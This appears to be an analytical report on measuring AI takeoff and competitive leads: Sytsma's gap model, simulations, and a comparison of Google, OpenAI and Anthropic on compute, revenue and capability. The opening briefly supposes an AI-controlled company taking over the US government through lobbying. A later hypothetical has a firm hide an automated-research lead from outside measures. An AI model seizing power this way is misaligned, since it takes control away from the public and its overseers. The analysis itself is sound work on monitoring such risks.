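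Kokotajlo still found it puzzling that power had changed hands quickly so many times in history when his model suggested this should be hard. One possible explanation is that small groups often take control of large ones without outgrowing them. He imagined a company, probably already controlled by its AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism. Thresholds based on shares would not provide warning of such a takeover.

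### Do the gaps shrink or widen?

Sytsma (2026), in the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, considers whether a lead is growing or shrinking instead of setting a threshold. A leader has a decisive economic advantage if its lead reinforces itself so that no policy available to the follower can restore the balance. By this definition, a small lead that keeps widening would count, unlike a large one that is closing.

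Sytsma models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how good their AI is. It changes at a rate that depends on its own size, and it grows faster when the leader uses more AI than the follower, because developers learn from use.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI they use. Better technology widens it, while imitation and saturated markets narrow it. A shortage of chips and data centers slows it down.
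- The hardware gap widens when the leader's higher income pays for more chips and data centers, and narrows as the follower builds its own.
- The income gap depends on technology, deployment, and how much other capital each economy has.

At the start, the leader also has a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware, which fades after a set number of months.

Whether the gaps then close depends on two kinds of force. If investment adjusts quickly and hardware is plentiful, the gaps widen when technology and deployment strengthen each other faster than diffusion closes them. If *a* and *b* are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps would close on their own, *c* is the boost that deployment gives to technology, and *d* is the boost that technology gives to deployment, the condition for widening is:

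*c* × *d* > *a* × *b*

In one of Sytsma's examples, both gaps would close on their own at a rate of 0.2 a year, so *a* × *b* is 0.04. Both boosts are 0.9, so their product is 0.81. Because 0.81 is larger than 0.04, the gaps widen, even though AI does not directly speed up its own improvement.

When hardware is scarce, the leader can use only as much AI as its chips allow. The boost from technology to deployment drops out, and what matters is how quickly income pays for new chips. If *m* is the boost that income gives to hardware and *h* is the rate at which the hardware gap closes on its own, the condition becomes:

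*c* × *m* > *a* × (*h* − *m*)

In another example, the technology, deployment and hardware gaps would each close on their own at 0.15 a year, *c* is 0.2, *d* is 0.4 and *m* is 0.05. The gaps close when hardware is scarce, because 0.01 is less than 0.015, but widen when it is plentiful, because 0.08 is more than 0.0225. The same leader could therefore have a temporary lead during a chip shortage and a lasting one after it ends.

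A lead can widen even while hardware is scarce. If the leader can spend its extra income on chips quickly enough, a shortage can protect its lead because the follower can't afford to keep up.

Sytsma doesn't claim to know these rates, and draws each one at random from a wide range:

| Quantity | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| How the technology gap feeds on itself (negative means it closes) | −0.30 to 0.50 | Studies of how research loses value, and estimates of an intelligence explosion |
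| How the deployment gap feeds on itself | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| How the hardware gap feeds on itself | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centers |
| Boost from deployment to technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Boost from technology to deployment | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| Boost from income to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | From today's cloud spending to wartime levels of investment |
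| How strongly hardware shortages slow deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |

A value of −0.14 means half the gap would close in about five years. In the model, one unit of AI labor can also be worth between 1 and 16 units of human labor. Each head start has a value between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means the leader's technology would be about 65% better than the follower's after a year.

### What the simulations show

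Sytsma ran the model for 20 simulated years and recorded how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's, an outcome called "DEA-100". If the economies start equal, reaching DEA-100 means the leader's annual growth rate is about 26 percentage points higher. If they have the same population, the leader ends up with 99% of their combined output, far beyond the majority threshold. Sytsma says the exact multiple isn't important, and that using 50 instead of 100 changes the result by only about one percentage point.

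| Head start | Investment adjusts | Gaps close | Gaps widen, but income stays below 100-fold | Income reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 3 months | Slowly | 24% | 38% | 39% |
| 24 months | Quickly | 22% | 16% | 62% |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20% | 21% | 58% |

The length of the head start barely affects whether the gaps close, but it does affect how far they widen within 20 years. This is evidence against using a lead in months as the only threshold, since a three-month lead can grow without limit under some conditions and a two-year lead can disappear under others.

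The percentages mostly reflect the ranges Sytsma chose and are not probabilities that a takeoff will be local. Five-eighths of the range for the technology-gap parameter is above zero, so in about that share of the 4,000 simulations, being ahead in technology directly makes the leader pull further ahead. Roughly 78% of these runs reached a 100-fold income gap (DEA-100), compared with about 5% of the others. As a result, 96% of the DEA-100 cases come from runs where the technology gap reinforces itself.

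The top of the range, 0.50, also depends on an assumption about locality. Sytsma starts from estimates that automated research would make software progress about four times as fast, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. If only 5% stayed with the leader, the figure would be about 0.1. Kokotajlo and Christiano disagreed about how much of an acceleration would spread beyond the leader, and the simulations don't settle it.

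"Widening" also covers some very mild cases. In the runs where the gaps widened but stayed below 100-fold, the leader's income after 20 years was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's, which few people would call a local takeoff. A measure therefore needs to include how fast the gap widens relative to how long the takeoff lasts.

Sytsma also tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. The strongest response tried combined restricting the leader's chips with slowing its research, at three levels of intensity. At the middle level, this prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of the cases without a self-reinforcing technology gap, but in only 6% of the cases with one. Acting earlier helped more than increasing the intensity. A fivefold income gap is therefore a plausible danger threshold for the follower when the technology gap reinforces itself,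 but the follower might still recover if the leader's growth came from reinvesting its income.

These results rest on strong assumptions: AI can do all human work, nobody loses control of it, each economy makes a single product, the rates never change, and there are no alliances or explicit trade in goods. Sytsma notes that if followers caught up faster as they fell further behind, runaway divergence would become a very large but finite gap. Assuming that humans remain partly irreplaceable would change the timing and size of the gap but wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

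### From two economies to firms

Some of this carries over to companies. The gaps match measures we already have: capability lead for technology, tokens or AI labor for deployment, compute for hardware, and revenue for income. The condition for widening also makes sense for a laboratory whose customers provide data that improve its models, and whose better models then attract more customers.

AI developers usually match a rival's record within months, though, whereas the fastest diffusion Sytsma allows would take a little over two years to close half of a technology gap. Suppose half of the technology gap between two firms closed every four months, a rate of about 2.1 a year, and the deployment gap closed at a rate of 0.2 a year. For the gaps to widen, the boost that technology gives deployment multiplied by the boost that deployment gives technology would have to exceed 0.42, about ten times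 the 0.04 in Sytsma's example.

Firms can also reinvest much faster than countries. The top of Sytsma's range corresponds to a country spending 10% of its GDP on AI infrastructure, while Anthropic spent about 59% of its revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. So the forces that widen gaps and the forces that close them are probably both stronger between firms, and we can't infer from simulations of countries which would be stronger.

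The biggest difference from the case of two economies is that a firm has many rivals, and they can work together. OpenAI's competitors, for example, can trade, rent chips to one another, or merge. A firm that pulled ahead of the runner-up could still fall behind its rivals combined, which is Christiano's objection. Firms also operate under governments that can tax them, break them up or take them over.

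We can already apply the test to compute. At the end of 2024, OpenAI had between 1.8 and 2.4 times as much compute as Anthropic, depending on which of Epoch's estimates for OpenAI is right. A year later it had about 1.5 times as much, so its relative lead was shrinking. If AI began doing most of the research, that trend could change within months, and a year-old estimate would be a poor guide to whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

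## Do the measures agree on who leads, and why do they diverge?

The measures don't agree on who leads. Google owns the most AI chips and probably serves the most tokens, but OpenAI was probably using the most compute at the end of 2025. Anthropic has the highest AI sales, at least among the companies that report them separately. Anthropic and OpenAI were level on the capability of their released models in late November 2026, when *Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (Parekh, 2026) put each company's best public model at about 174 on Epoch AI's index.

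| Measure | First place | By how much | Date | Error | Who publishes it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips owned | Google | 25% of the world's compute, at most about twice the runner-up | December 2025 | 4.25–5.85 million H100e | Epoch AI | Partly, from chip designers' accounts |
| Compute used | OpenAI | 1.1 times Google DeepMind | December 2025 | Either could be ahead | Epoch AI | Partly, from OpenAI's power figures |
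| Tokens served | Google, probably | 24% of one estimate of the world total | May 2026 | No range; the true share could be 1% or 2% | Google | No |
| AI cognitive labor | Unknown | Unknown | October 2025, for OpenAI only | A 750-fold range | Epoch AI | No |
| Revenue from AI models | Anthropic | 1.7 times OpenAI | Third quarter of 2026 | About 10% from accounting; no figure for Google | Anthropic; leaks for OpenAI | Only Anthropic's |
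| Value added | Anthropic | 0.03% of world GDP, against roughly zero for OpenAI | Autumn 2026 | Doubles if research counts as investment | Nobody; outsiders calculate it | Partly |
| Capability of released models | Anthropic and OpenAI | Level on one index; Anthropic 1.5 months ahead on another | November 2026 | Several months | Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis | Mostly, by testing the models |
| Capability of unreleased models | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown | Only OpenAI, in part | No |
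| Independence from suppliers | Google | Has its own data centers and chip designs, but still needs TSMC | 2026 | No agreed scale | Nobody | Partly |

The margin for chips owned is a limit because Epoch AI's individual ownership shares for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle don't appear above. Together the three own about 36%, so the largest owns at least 12%.

### Do the dates explain it?

Some of the disagreement comes from comparing figures from different dates. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was first in compute used, revenue and capability. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue run rate then at $9 billion and the two companies' combined rate at $30 billion, which leaves about $21 billion for OpenAI. By the end of July 2026, Anthropic had reportedly passed OpenAI, reaching $65 billion, compared with just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August.

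The compute figures are older than that reversal, and the stock of chips has changed a lot since. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. That is 40% of the compute Google owned at the end of 2025, though some of those chips were probably for Anthropic and other customers. Google may have extended its lead in compute owned, and DeepMind may have passed OpenAI in compute used.

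Contracts hint at who will have the most compute later. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, of which $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026)). Parekh puts OpenAI's at about $750 billion. These commitments cover compute to be bought over many years, so they can't show who has more today.

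The revenue comparison has a smaller problem of the same kind. Parekh compares Anthropic's run rate of $81 billion in October with about $70 billion for OpenAI. But according to Financial Express' *Anthropic vs OpenAI*, OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year and was pitching investors on $50 billion in October. With the October figure for both, Anthropic's lead is 1.6-fold instead of 1.2-fold.

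### Which measures can anyone calculate?

Outsiders can already calculate a listed company's revenue, public models' scores and the number of chips sold. These figures have errors, but two careful people would get similar answers.

Estimates of compute use, token shares, value added and dependence on suppliers all require heavy assumptions. For example, Epoch AI's compute estimate for Meta's laboratory depends on the lab's share of Meta's running compute, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 33% to 81%. The lab has about two and a half times as much compute at the high end as at the low end. Calculating token shares requires a world total, which nobody has counted.

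Nobody can yet calculate a company's share of AI cognitive labor, its lead in unreleased models, or how much of its progress comes from other people's ideas. The first two are unknown mostly because the laboratories keep secret how many tokens their models use per finished task, how much compute runs their in-house agents, and how their unreleased models perform. The third would be difficult to calculate even with full access to the laboratories' data.

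Unfortunately, the easiest quantities to calculate, such as revenue, are also the furthest from what would drive a takeoff.

### Why the leaders differ

Google ranks first on compute when the measure counts chips owned, and OpenAI ranks first when it counts chips used. OpenAI rents its chips, and DeepMind used only about a third of the chips that Google owned.

Counting only research compute might put DeepMind first. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 900,000 H100-equivalents for research. Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that mostly covers shared AI research, a little less than OpenAI's $19 billion of research expenses, but Google's own chips probably cost it less than half as much per hour as OpenAI pays for rented ones. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100-equivalents for research.

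Meta is the clearest case of a company with a lot of compute but no lead in capability. At the end of 2025, it owned about 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI used, and its laboratory had 84% as much compute as Anthropic. But no Meta model has held first place on Epoch AI's index since early 2024, when the lead began changing hands regularly.

One reason the measures diverge is that Meta was using about half of its running chips to choose posts and advertisements. Another is timing. Meta reorganised its AI work in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg promised the new laboratory "industry-leading levels of compute", but chips that arrive in December can't improve a model released that summer.

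Efficiency matters too, since Anthropic reached first place with about two-thirds as much compute as OpenAI. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity and quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently. An efficiency advantage doesn't change a developer's share of the world's chips.

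A developer that keeps its best model in-house can also have a lead that produces no sales. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that more than two dozen sources think the gap between AI's power and human control is widening quickly. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic mathematician has already used an unreleased Claude to present a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics.

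OpenAI has published some evidence of how far ahead its unreleased model is. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's internal perplexity figures, where lower is better. Parekh reads the logarithm of perplexity off OpenAI's chart as about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for the unreleased model.

The two public models came out two and a half months apart, so at that pace the unreleased one is nearly four months ahead. But with an error of only 0.005 in each reading, the lead could be anywhere from about two to ten months. We also can't compare it with Anthropic's best private model, because no other laboratory has published its scores.

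Token counts and revenue diverge when cheap models process a large share of the tokens. Chinese developers' models account for about 66% of use on OpenRouter, but the six leading Chinese companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Part of this gap exists because OpenRouter's customers are unusual, and much of the rest is due to low prices.

Vinod Khosla argues that tokens are a better measure than revenue of who is leading. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* reports his view that OpenAI is gaining share because it charges less per token. As an early OpenAI investor, he has an interest in the answer, but the argument is reasonable. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was 59% of Anthropic's, so it sold more tokens if its average price was below 59% of Anthropic's. Neither company publishes the figures needed to check this.

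Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns by running OpenAI's models for Microsoft's customers, according to Epoch AI. This usage can therefore grow without increasing OpenAI's revenue.

The hardest lead to spot is a small one that automated research is starting to widen. Suppose two developers have equal scores on Epoch AI's index, and one doubles its pace from 14 points a year to 28. After a month, it leads by 1.2 points, which is well within the index's error. Its lead takes about six months to reach 7 points.

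Something like this could be happening now. By Parekh's reading, OpenAI's log-perplexity fell about five times as much in 2026 as in the previous three years combined. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI attributes the drop mainly to long-term research and compute, and only partly to automation, although AI made meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, and Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the sudden drop is an artifact of the measurement. Even if the drop is real, every leading developer may have sped up by the same amount.

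### A private lead with 12% of the compute

A hypothetical case shows how far the measures could drift apart. Suppose A uses 12% of the world's AI compute and is level with its rivals. It automates its research and keeps the results private, selling models about as good as everyone else's. Assume that:

- A's research goes twice as fast as before in the first six months, then three, four and five times as fast in the next three half-years, while its rivals keep their old pace.
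- A's compute grows as fast as the world's, so its share stays at 12%.
- A cuts the part of its compute that serves customers from 50% to 10%, while its rivals stay at 50%.
- A's private models do twice as much work per chip for every year of progress they are ahead.

The last assumption is conservative, because the cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling much faster than that. All of A's compute counts as AI labor, whether A uses it to serve customers or to do research.

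| Month | Private lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Share of AI labor | Share of tokens sold | Share of compute | Best public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 12% | 12% | 12% | Level |
| 6 | 6 | 15% | 10% | 12% | Level |
| 12 | 18 | 24% | 8% | 12% | Level |
| 18 | 36 | 47% | 5% | 12% | Level |
| 24 | 60 | 80% | 3% | 12% | Level |

In month 24, A is five years ahead, so its private models do 2⁵, or 32, times as much work per chip. They run on 90% of A's compute, so A supplies 12 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 32) = 347 units of labor. Its rivals supply 88, which gives A 80% of the total.

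The private lead grows first, and only A can see it. The share of AI labor rises later and takes a year and a half to pass 50%. The compute share and the public index never show the change. A's share of tokens falls even as its lead grows, so an outsider who followed Khosla's advice would conclude that A was failing.

A's revenue would also be misleading. If the industry's total sales tripled every year and prices were equal, A's sales would nearly double in the first year and then stall. Its share of world output would rise sharply only once it started selling its private models or their inventions. If it released its best model in month 24, the gap on the index would immediately go from zero to 70 points, assuming the tests were still hard enough to measure it.

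A's accounts would give outsiders their best warning. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If A's compute grew at that rate for two years, it would need 6.25 times as much. Chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so its bill would rise about 3.7-fold while its sales only doubled. A would need increasing funding from investors or a government, which a listed company would have to disclose. A project inside a rich parent company could hide this much more easily.

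The result depends heavily on how long A can keep its methods secret. If rivals could copy them within four months, A's lead in month 24 would be only 20 months of progress at the old pace, which A covers in four months at five times the speed. Its share of AI labor would then be under 30% instead of 80%.

### Half the compute and no lead

If B uses 50% of the world's compute but its best models, public and private, are no better than its rivals', it still passes the majority threshold for a local takeoff measured by compute. Its share alone adds 2,500 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, enough to make the market highly concentrated under American merger guidelines, while A's 12% adds 144.

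If B divides its compute between research and customers as its rivals do, it also has half of the tokens and half of the AI labor. Its share of revenue might be smaller, because customers can get equally good models elsewhere. B therefore can't charge a premium and may have to cut prices to keep its chips in use. It would probably need another profitable business to pay for the chips, as Google and Meta have.

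B is unlikely to stay level with a rival that has 10% of the compute. If progress grows with the square root of research labor, B would improve 2.2 times as fast, gaining 31 points in a year while the rival gains 14. B would then be 17 points ahead, or about 15 months of the rival's progress. Unlike A's lead, B's could be predicted from its compute share, which is high before the lead appears.

If B still had no lead after a year, it might be using its chips for advertising, as Meta does, or its discoveries might be reaching competitors as fast as it makes them. Extra compute might also help research much less than the square-root rule implies. Only this last explanation would make compute a poor measure of research strength in general.

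### Could one indicator combine them?

The obvious way to combine the measures is to average an actor's shares. The table shows this average for A after 24 months and for B at the start.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of compute | 12% | 50% |
| Share of tokens sold | 3% | 50% |
| Share of AI labor | 80% | 50% |
| Average of all three | 32% | 50% |
| Average with three-quarters of the weight on labor | 62% | 50% |
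| Average without labor | 7% | 50% |

If the indicator weights its components equally, B looks far more dominant than A, although A does four-fifths of the world's AI work. Putting most of the weight on labor reverses the order. Which actor ranks first therefore depends on the weights, and there is no neutral way to choose them. Political scientists' index of national capability has the same problem.

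Missing data make the problem worse, because nobody can measure AI labor yet and a real indicator would probably leave it out. A's score would then fall from 12% to 7% over the two years in which A took over most of the world's AI research.

An average also looks more precise than it is, because it hides the uncertainty in each measure. Anthropic's revenue figure is accurate to within a few percent, while the estimate of OpenAI's digital workers spans a factor of 750. Averaging can also hide opposite trends, because A's rising share of labor and falling share of tokens partly cancel out.

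In some cases, multiplying the measures would make more sense than averaging them. The formula for AI labor already multiplies, which is why A can have so much AI labor with 12% of the chips. Multiplying avoids arbitrary weights, but it requires a figure for the private models, figures for the same actor on the same date, and a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Even then, it would leave out dependence on suppliers, which limits what an actor can do with its labor.

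Perplexity could supply part of the missing figure, because laboratories can test a model long before release. But scores from different laboratories are hard to compare, partly because laboratories split text into tokens differently (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*). Outside evaluators could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and scoring predictions per character instead of per token.

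The gains from later training, which perplexity doesn't measure, can also be large. thezvi notes that OpenAI's score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. But the GPT-5.2 generation set a record on Epoch AI's index. A developer could lead on perplexity and trail on the tasks that matter for research, so evaluators would also have to test the finished private models on real research.
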